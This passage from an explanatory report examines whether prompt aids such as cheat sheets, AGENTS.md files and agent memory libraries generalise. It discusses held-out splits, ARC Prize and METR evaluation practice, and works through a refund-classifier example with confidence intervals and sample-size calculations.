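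Yang and colleagues measure gains against having no document at all, while Zhou and colleagues measure them against a sensible human-written procedure, which included checking the work thoroughly before announcing that it was finished. When Zhou and colleagues started SkillOpt and GEPA from a three-word document instead, GPT-6 Luna's score on business workflows rose by 18 to 19 points, but only to the level of the runs that had started from the human-written procedure. Optimisation seems to help a lot when someone starts with nothing, but very little when they already have decent general advice.

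### Moving a document elsewhere

Yang and colleagues also used finished documents in other settings without further tuning. In the table, Codex and Claude Code are programs that run a model as an agent, and both ran GPT-5.5. The last column gives the score of a document learned in the new setting.

| Document learned on | Used on | No document | Moved | Learned there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets, Codex | Spreadsheets, Claude Code | 22.1% | 81.8% | 80.4% |
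| Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 | Spreadsheets, GPT-5.4 nano | 23.5% | 26.5% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics, Codex | Mathematics, Claude Code | 40.8% | 42.4% | 56.5% |
| OlympiadBench, GPT-5.4 | Omni-MATH, GPT-5.4 | 56.6% | 60.3% | not given |

All four documents still helped after being moved, but only the first kept its full value. Only the last row involves a change of benchmark, from one collection of competition mathematics to another. Two smaller models gained 1.3 and 1.8 points from the same transfer. These gains are small and the benchmarks are similar, so they are weak evidence for transfer to new kinds of task.

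Zhou and colleagues tested larger changes, using three documents with a different model and six on a different benchmark. Only one of the nine beat the starting document, by 1.9 points, and most of the others scored several points below it. Agents that used the terminal-repair documents on business workflows still read 24% to 49% more text than with the starting document. They evidently followed the rules in the new setting, without much benefit.

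With DeepSeek, the starting document beat no document by 8.6 points on business workflows, so a moved document that scored a few points below the starting one could still have been better than none.

### Instruction files for code repositories

Many software projects now keep a file, often called AGENTS.md, that every coding agent reads before it starts work. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested such files on 138 tasks from 12 little-known repositories and 300 tasks from well-known ones. They used each file as it stood before the real fix, so it couldn't contain the solution.

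Model-written files lowered the success rate by 2% on the first group and 0.5% on the second. Files by the projects' own developers, available only for the first group, raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. The model-written files increased costs by about a fifth.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used the Python tool uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. Overviews of the code were less useful, and agents with a file took no fewer steps to reach the code that needed changing. Capable agents can find their way around a repository, so describing it adds little. A project's unusual conventions are harder to guess, though following them may not raise an agent's score on a test of whether the code works.

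### Retrieving the wrong entry

A large library needs a way to choose which entries the model sees, and that choice can make the model's answers worse even if every entry is correct. Suppose one entry explains how to cool a liquid and another how to heat it. Their descriptions share most of their words, so a search for "heat the water" may return the cooling procedure. Neither entry is overfitted, and rewriting the procedure wouldn't help.

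*STRATA* (2026) describes a case like this in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory. An agent without memory solved a family of tasks about finding living things. An agent that stored concrete procedures retrieved one for a similar-looking but opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. The paper proposes linking entries with opposite goals, so that retrieving one also brings up a warning about the other. This raised the ScienceWorld score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links by hand and to 96.7 when a rule placed them. The 96.7 is better evidence, because people who place links by hand may already know which tasks fail.

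An entry may be unsafe to reuse even if it resembles the current task and has worked before. *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) notes that most systems pass a retrieved memory to the agent without checking whether its actions and assumptions still apply.

A stored belief can also go out of date, even when the search picks the right entry. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes Claude Opus 5 playing a game in which one control reverses between levels. In all three runs, the model carried the control's direction from level 4 into level 5, where it was wrong. One run corrected the stored value and was wrong again at level 6, where the control had flipped back. The other two rewrote their programs to take the direction as an input, and at level 6 they found the right one within a few actions. The lesson "the control may be reversed,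 so test it" held on every level, unlike "the control is reversed".

### Lessons that carried over

Some libraries do help with quite different work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming benchmark and found that they generally helped. The gain grew with the number of memories and was largest with nine source domains, which is evidence against the idea that most entries are useful only where they came from. Agents also failed at times, for example by reusing a procedure where it didn't apply or trusting a check that proved nothing.

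*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026) tested a harder transfer by swapping memories between the agents of the two users whose tasks overlapped least. Accuracy rose moderately without further updates to the memories. Agents that could keep updating the swapped memories did about as well as agents that had started with an empty memory, so the borrowed lessons were useful but not essential.

The lessons that carry over best seem to be procedures that an agent could follow but wouldn't think of. Han and Zhang describe the few helpful documents in their test this way. In SkillsBench, the documents behind the ten largest gains included working scripts with sensible settings, the quirks of a data source and the exact file format a checker expects. One task's score rose from 1.9% to 94.4%. Such details are specific to a tool or format, but they remain true in any task that uses it.

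General advice can also transfer to benchmarks it wasn't written for. The starting document that Zhou and colleagues used came from a public collection and was unrelated to their benchmarks. With its advice to check before finishing, models scored higher than they did without a document in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, and the average gain over all six was 4.5 points. The one loss, of 2 points, was on a benchmark with only 18 test tasks.

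*STRATA* finds that stored procedures transfer more strongly than abstract advice because an agent can execute them directly. For the same reason, they do more damage when applied where they don't fit. One way to keep the benefit is to require more evidence before storing a rule. *XRepoSkill* (2026), a system for coding agents, checks each candidate rule on runs other than those that suggested it, and treats the rule as transferable only if the same behaviour recurs in several repositories.

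## Designing splits that expose fragile aids

A system that accepts a lesson only after it has worked in several code repositories is using a split, because it tests the lesson on repositories the lesson didn't come from. The author of a cheat sheet can do the same, but has to decide how the test problems should differ from the tuning problems, because an aid can pass one split and fail another.

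### What each kind of split can reveal

| Split | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out problems | Copied answers, luck in choosing a version | Rules that hold only for this source |
| Whole groups held out | Facts that help with only one topic, document or repository | Rules that hold in every group of this source but not elsewhere |
| Changed answer balance | A lean towards one answer | Rules that fail on a new kind of true or false problem |
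| Changed difficulty or structure | Stored facts and procedures that cover only familiar problems | Which change did the damage, if several things changed |
| Problems filtered against known shortcuts | Reliance on those shortcuts | Shortcuts nobody thought of |
| Later problems | Leaks from older problems, facts that have gone out of date | Whether age or difficulty caused a fall |
| Private set | Tuning on published problems | Anything about problems unlike its own |

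Random splits work badly when problems come in families. For example, one nine-element table refutes all twelve algebra problems that share the central groupoid law. If six are in the tuning set and six in the held-out set, a sheet with that table will do well on the held-out six, and its author may conclude that the sheet generalizes. Keeping all problems with the same first law on one side of the split prevents this. Mirror-image problems belong in the same group too, because reversing the operation in a counterexample to one problem gives a counterexample to its mirror image.

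Lumer and colleagues grouped the questions for their research agent by the one source article each came from. They assigned whole groups first to the test set, then to validation, then to tuning. The test questions covered 254 topics, and the other two sets covered 12 topics each. They also wrote 96 new questions about the tuning topics. A prompt that does well on the old questions but not on the new ones has probably memorised answers, while one that does well on both may contain useful facts about the topics.

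Testing a different balance of true and false answers often requires no new problems. If the author knows the recall on each class, the accuracy formula gives the expected score for any mix, as long as the problems within each class stay the same.

Changes of difficulty or structure are easiest to interpret one at a time. In the algebra contest, Saha's sheet worked on order5, which had longer laws, but not on extra_hard, whose problems were selected differently. If the organisers had combined both changes in one set, contestants might have attributed the sheet's failure to the longer laws.

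Filtering a test set down to the problems a model got wrong can make a useless cheat sheet look helpful. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 1,000 problems correctly, independently in every run, and an author builds a "hard" set from the 400 or so it got wrong in one run. The recorded baseline on that set is zero, but the model will score about 60% on a second run, so even a blank cheat sheet will seem to add about 60 points. The effect is smaller in practice because real models repeat many of their mistakes, but the author should still rerun the baseline after filtering.

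Test problems written after both the model's release and the aid's last edit cannot have leaked into either. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on 25 public puzzle games. Two of the tested models came out after the games, and their training data may include them, so the paper treats the results only as evidence that the public set is saturated.

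A private set restricts who can see the problems, but its usefulness still depends on how they were selected. *Continual-ARC* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, runs the contestant's code where the private puzzles are kept, so the puzzles never reach the contestant's machine. To check that the private puzzles were new, its developers tried 400 existing puzzle-solving programs on the candidate puzzles, and none reproduced a candidate's rule. They then ran each candidate's own solution on 1,920 public puzzles and dropped six candidates that matched at least one.

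### How general the aid should be

The right splits depend on what the aid is for. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a critique of benchmarks for software agents, distinguishes four levels of generality and argues that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more the held-out set should differ from what developers could tune on.

| Level | Example | What to hold out | Benchmarks that did |
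|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | One kind of school arithmetic problem | Fresh problems from the same distribution | 1 of 1 |
| Task-specific | Booking flights, even after the website changes | Problems from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 |
| Domain-general | Any task on the web | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 |
| General-purpose | Web tasks and robotics | Whole domains | 0 of 2 |

Only 5 of the 17 benchmarks had a suitable held-out set, even though a stated plan to create one was enough to count. Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level of generality a benchmark's developers had in mind.

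The main example is WebArena, a benchmark with 812 tasks on copies of six websites. STeP, the leading agent at the time, scored 35.8%, over 10 points more than the next best. Its developers had written procedures for the benchmark's specific tasks. For instance, the agent opened a user's profile by adding "/user/" and the name to the site's address, which stops working if the site changes the format of its addresses. Holding out random WebArena tasks would not reveal this weakness, because those tasks use the same six sites. Small risks also add up when an agent uses many of these procedures. If each has a 2% chance of having broken and a task needs 30, at least one will fail on about 45% of tasks.

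An algebra cheat sheet is task-specific, since the question stays the same while the problems vary. A prompt library for "coding" is domain-general, so its author should hold out whole kinds of task, because new problems of a familiar kind are too weak a test. *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a survey, found that studies still used "generalisation" to mean quite different things. It proposes that researchers state where each claim belongs in a hierarchy, such as household work, then object manipulation, then indoor settings.

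### Public and private tasks at ARC Prize

The ARC Prize Foundation takes unusual care over its splits. Its ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC-AGI-2 has 120 private tasks and 120 "semi-private" ones, which might leak because ARC Prize sends them to commercial models. ARC Prize reports the best scores only on these two sets.

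ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games without instructions: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the private games deliberately use different mechanics from the public ones. If developers can train on huge numbers of similar puzzles, a private set that resembles the public one tests little that is new. While solving a puzzle from an older ARC benchmark, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's code numbers for colours, though the prompt had not mentioned them. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had trained on plenty of ARC data.

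The ARC Prize Foundation distinguishes two forms of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means using knowledge of the public games to build an agent, then testing it on those same games. To show how far this can go, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. Private games reveal this kind of overfitting. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. An agent with good general advice about such games may also do well on the private ones, so only a test in another domain would show how narrow the agent is.

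ARC Prize also hired researchers to build harnesses, the programs and instructions that surround a model, around three public games. It then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On BP35, another game, it scored 0% either way. These results are better evidence that transfer was uneven than that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, as *ARC-AGI-3* concludes. TR87 was not one of the three tuning games, so its 97-point gain looks like successful transfer.

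ARC Prize accepts an outside submission's score only if its public and semi-private scores differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 or 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit seems too strict. With 120 tasks and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of a score is 4.6 points, so the semi-private score alone would be off by more than 3 points about half the time. An agent that hasn't overfit could easily fail the check, unless the two sets are matched closely enough that chance matters much less than in a random sample.

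Raw scores are also hard to compare when nobody is sure which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but the foundation's current policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. Running a no-aid baseline on both sets would avoid this problem, because researchers could then compare the aid's gain over the baseline on each set.

*ARC-AGI-3*, Stanford AIMS Lab's catalogue entry for the benchmark, notes that ARC Prize publishes results for individual games only for the public set. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking which private games an aid improved results on and which it worsened them on. Organisers could publish the number of games in each group without revealing the games.

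Researchers without access to a private set often have to tune and test on the same public one. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) compares several harnesses on 400 public tasks and acknowledges that choosing configurations on the same tasks is a limitation. It argues that differences between harnesses are still meaningful because any bias in the public set affects them all. This is reasonable for contamination that helps every harness equally, but choosing configurations on the test tasks favours whichever one scored best on them.

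### Development tasks and test tasks

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities also want to know what a model can do with good prompts and tools, so they have to improve these before testing, a process called elicitation. Under guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that runs such tests, evaluators make their improvements on a development set and then score the model on a separate test set.

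METR sorts failures by whether a fix would work on other tasks. Some fixes help on nearly all tasks, such as repairing a bug that cuts off the instructions or adding the current date to the prompt. Evaluators may make these fixes even during the final test. If only a task-specific hint would fix a failure, METR counts the failure as a real limitation of the model. Other fixes fall in between, helping on some tasks and hurting on others. For example, telling an agent to check every step may prevent errors on short tasks but use up its token budget on long ones.

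For these in-between cases, METR lets evaluators either make the fix on the development set and accept the remaining test failures, or patch the failures during the test. Patching makes sense for evaluators worried about underestimating a dangerous model, but it would be a mistake when testing a cheat sheet, because it would turn the test set into a tuning set.

If the development score is much higher than the test score, METR suspects overfitting, especially when the two sets produce different kinds of failure. It then recommends running a less tuned version of the agent on the test set to see whether the extra tuning lowered the score. Cheat-sheet authors can do the same by testing an early draft alongside the final one. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet tried in a full evaluation. When METR measured the effect of its own elicitation, it used a mixed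 collection of new tasks, separate from the tasks it had used to develop its agent.

### A protocol, worked through

The shop's refund sheet raised accuracy from 60% to 77% on fresh retail messages and from 55% to 66% on trade messages. Its author now wants to know whether the sheet really helps less with trade customers.

1. **Freeze the sheet.** Save the exact text and write down which splits to compare before seeing any results. Here there are three, with 600 messages each: fresh retail messages, retail messages about product lines absent from the tuning set, and trade messages. A refund is due in half of each set.
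2. **Run everything in one pipeline.** Score every message with and without the sheet, using the same model, provider, template and token limit.
3. **Pair the answers.** For each split, count the answers that the sheet corrected and the ones it spoiled.
4. **Report recall by class.** Separate the messages where a refund is due from the others.
5. **Compare the gains.** Calculate the difference in gain between splits, with a confidence interval.

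An author who changes the harness along with the split could mistake the harness's effect for an effect of the problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7% on the semi-private games with a harness that let it keep only its own visible notes. It reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves.

The shop gets these results:

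| Split | No sheet | With sheet | Corrected | Spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh retail | 60.0% | 77.0% | 132 | 30 | +17.0 |
| New product lines | 59.0% | 74.0% | 126 | 36 | +15.0 |
| Trade customers | 55.0% | 66.0% | 120 | 54 | +11.0 |

Let R be the number of corrected answers, G the number of spoiled ones and n the number of messages. The gain is g = (R − G)/n, and its standard error is

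√(((R + G)/n − g²)/n)

The standard error of the gain is √((0.27 − 0.029)/600), or 2.0 points, for fresh retail messages and 2.2 points for trade messages. The two sets contain different messages, so the squared standard errors add, and the 6.0-point difference between the gains has a standard error of 2.9. The 95% confidence interval is 6.0 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or about 0.2 to 11.8 points. The sheet probably does help less with trade customers, but the shortfall could be tiny or cancel most of the gain. For new product lines the interval runs from −3.6 to 7.6 points, so the test showed no clear difference.

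The recalls are more worrying:

| Split | Refund due: no sheet | Refund due: with sheet | Not due: no sheet | Not due: with sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh retail | 70% | 78% | 50% | 76% |
| New product lines | 68% | 74% | 50% | 74% |
| Trade customers | 69% | 58% | 41% | 74% |

The sheet makes the model refuse more trade customers who deserve a refund. It still raises the overall score, because it prevents even more undeserved refunds. If a share t of trade customers were due a refund, the sheet would change accuracy by 33 − 44t points, so it would lower accuracy once t passed 75%. The cause might be a rule such as "no till receipt, no refund", since trade customers receive invoices instead. The author can delete that rule, but the revised sheet then needs a test on new trade messages.

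With many splits, some difference will probably look significant by luck, so the author should name the main comparison in advance or require stronger evidence for each comparison. When problems come in groups, the author should calculate the confidence interval with groups as the units. Lumer and colleagues resampled individual questions to get their interval, although they had about two per topic. If the results for two questions on the same topic have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error should be about 14% larger. With twenty questions per topic and the same correlation, it would be about 2.6 times as large.

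### How many problems it takes

Let c be the share of answers that the aid changes, in either direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference D between two gains, at the usual 5% significance level, each split needs about

n = 15.7 × c / D²

problems. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the 80% chance, and the 2 from having two splits. The formula ignores the small g² term, so it slightly overstates the number.

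| Answers the aid changes | To detect 5 points | To detect 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 630 per split | 160 per split |
| 25% | 1,570 per split | 390 per split |
| 40% | 2,510 per split | 630 per split |

A substantial prompt rewrite might realistically change a quarter of the answers. In Mitra and Mahmud's hearsay experiments, new prompts changed between a quarter and a third. Comparing the gains on two splits requires twice as many problems in each split as detecting a gain on a single split.

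Few cheat-sheet authors have 1,570 problems per split. In the algebra contest, hard2 had 200 and hard3 had 400. For a sheet that changes a quarter of the answers, comparing those two sets can reliably detect a difference in gain of about 12 points or more. Comparing hard1, which had 69 problems, with hard2 can reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. Authors with small sets can still run the comparison, but they should report a wide interval and not treat "no significant difference" as proof of transfer.

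Equal gains in points can also mean different things when the baselines differ. A model that already gets 92% of normal algebra problems right can't gain more than 8 points on them. It helps to also report the share of baseline errors that the aid corrected. In the shop, that share was 55% for fresh retail messages and 44% for trade messages.

### The test applied to AN3c

AN3c, the sheet that Cázares tuned on hard1, got 54 of 69 problems right there (78.3%) and 30 of 50 on hard2 (60.0%). The standard error of the difference is

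√(0.783 × 0.217/69 + 0.600 × 0.400/50) ≈ 8.5 points

The 18.3-point fall is therefore about 2.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 35 points. This is modest evidence that the score really fell. By the same calculation, the fall is more than 16 standard errors for 98_hard200, the contest sheet that scored 99.0% on hard2 and 56.3% on hard3.

Weighting true and false problems equally on both sets removes the effect of the answer balance and shrinks the difference to 16.0 points. The standard error rises to 8.8 because the few true problems now count for more. The difference is therefore 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

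Even if the score certainly fell, that would not show that the sheet helps less, because Cázares gives no baseline for hard1. If the model without a sheet also scores 18 points higher on hard1, AN3c helps equally on both sets. The comparison needs a baseline run on hard1, which would take only 69 model calls. It also needs a run of AN3c on fresh problems selected in the same way, because the 69 hard1 problems were the tuning set.

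### Scoring that removes the reward for guessing

Splits are more informative when guessing doesn't raise the score. The simplest way to achieve this for true-or-false questions is negative marking, which gives one point for a right answer, minus one for a wrong one and zero for "don't know". Random guessing then scores zero on average. If a wrong answer loses three points instead, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

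Even with negative marking, giving the same answer every time can earn points if the answers are unbalanced. On hard1, always answering "false" would earn 45 points and lose 24, for a total of 21 out of 69. Averaging the recalls on true and false problems removes this advantage, because any constant answer then scores 50%. But a rule of thumb can still beat 50% on either measure. Heath's decision tree, which contained no mathematics, scored 80% on a balanced set.

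The algebra contest's second stage also required a proof or counterexample in Lean for each answer, according to the rules in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*. A checking program accepted or rejected each submission, with no partial credit. Contestants submitted programs of up to 500 KB instead of cheat sheets, and each program had up to an hour per problem in the main track. The final evaluation used problems the organisers had held back, including some with five-operation laws.

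This scoring removes the reward for guessing but not for memorising. In the tests by Kissas, the median accepted certificate on the final problems was 255 bytes. At that size, a 500 KB program could store nearly 2,000 certificates, more than the 1,669 public problems, though some proofs are far longer. Only the held-back problems guard against a program that stores its answers. Ma and colleagues, whose program solved every public problem, therefore say that this result is no evidence about the hidden set.

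Kissas's program solved 199 of the 200 final problems and tied for sixth place. In a local rerun without any language model it solved the same 199, including all 50 extra-hard problems. Kissas then built two further sets from the Equational Theories Project, leaving out every public problem:

| Set | What it tests | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Final evaluation | The contest's mix of problems | 199 of 200 |
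| Long chains | True implications that follow from 15 to 19 known implications in a row | 197 of 200 |
| Boundary | False implications, nearly all of which have only infinite counterexamples | 147 of 821 |

The boundary set in the final evaluation could hardly have revealed the weakness. Kissas's program refuted 100 of the set's problems, all with counterexamples of 2 to 11 elements, so at most one problem, the one it left unsolved, could have needed an infinite magma.

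Even a score of 147 out of 821 problems, or 18%, makes the program look more versatile than it is. All 147 solutions use one stored infinite magma or its mirror image, and they cover only six of the 110 first laws in the set, or about 5%. Reporting results by group, in this case by first law, as well as by problem shows how narrow the success is.

However, the program failed safely. It gave no answer on the problems it couldn't solve, and the checker accepted every certificate it submitted. A cheat sheet with the same gap would typically have led the model to answer "true" to these false implications, and ordinary scoring can't distinguish that kind of error from bad reasoning.

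### When specialisation is a fault

One objection to this testing is that many aids have only one job. A shop that sells only to retail customers has no reason to care how its refund sheet works for trade customers. If it insisted that the sheet work for both, it might replace a very good retail sheet with a mediocre general one.

Kapoor and colleagues accept this point. They say that STeP's design makes sense for its developers' goal of carrying out fixed tasks known in advance. They object to readers treating its WebArena score as a measure of how well it would handle the web in general. The two contests in this section also have different goals. ARC Prize aims to measure general intelligence, so it counts advice written specifically for its games as overfitting, whereas the algebra contest's organisers asked for that kind of specialised advice.

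The objection holds for the distribution gap but not for an adaptivity gap. If a retail sheet scores 85% on its tuning messages and 77% on fresh retail messages, the 85% overstates its accuracy on the only kind of message it is meant to handle. By the same standard, 98_hard200 is a successful specialist only if it would score nearly as well on fresh problems selected the way hard2 was.

When an aid's gain merely disappears on other problems, that is usually a limitation to report. Kissas's program, for example, is weak on the boundary set, which covers about one in 27,000 of all the project's pairs of laws. Someone with randomly chosen problems would almost never notice the weakness, but someone who studies infinite magmas would need to know about it, and Kissas reports it clearly.

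Harm on other problems is more serious, but whether it is a defect depends on how often the aid will meet them. Suppose a retail sheet adds 17 points on retail messages and costs 5 on trade messages. If a share w of messages comes from trade customers and the shop can't tell them apart, the average gain is 17 − 22w points. The sheet is worth using until trade messages make up 77% of the total. But a general sheet that adds 12 points everywhere would be better as soon as w passed 23%. If the shop can recognise trade messages, it should use the specialised sheet for retail only. (All of this assumes that the two kinds of mistake cost the same. Refusing a refund that the customer is owed may cost far more than granting one too many.)

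A known distribution can also change. When a shop revises its refund policy or a website changes its addresses, a sheet that was right last year can start to do harm, even if it is still used for the same task. An aid that will stay in use therefore needs to be robust to likely changes, even if its author never intends it for anything else. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers identify likely changes and test for those, since nobody can test for every change. The shop could compare performance on each month's new messages with and without the sheet, and withdraw the sheet when the gain disappears.

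An honest report of the refund sheet's effect would include the model, the period, and the 17-point gain in accuracy on this shop's retail messages, with a 95% interval of 13 to 21. It would also include the results on trade messages, where the sheet raises overall accuracy but makes the model refuse more customers who are owed a refund.
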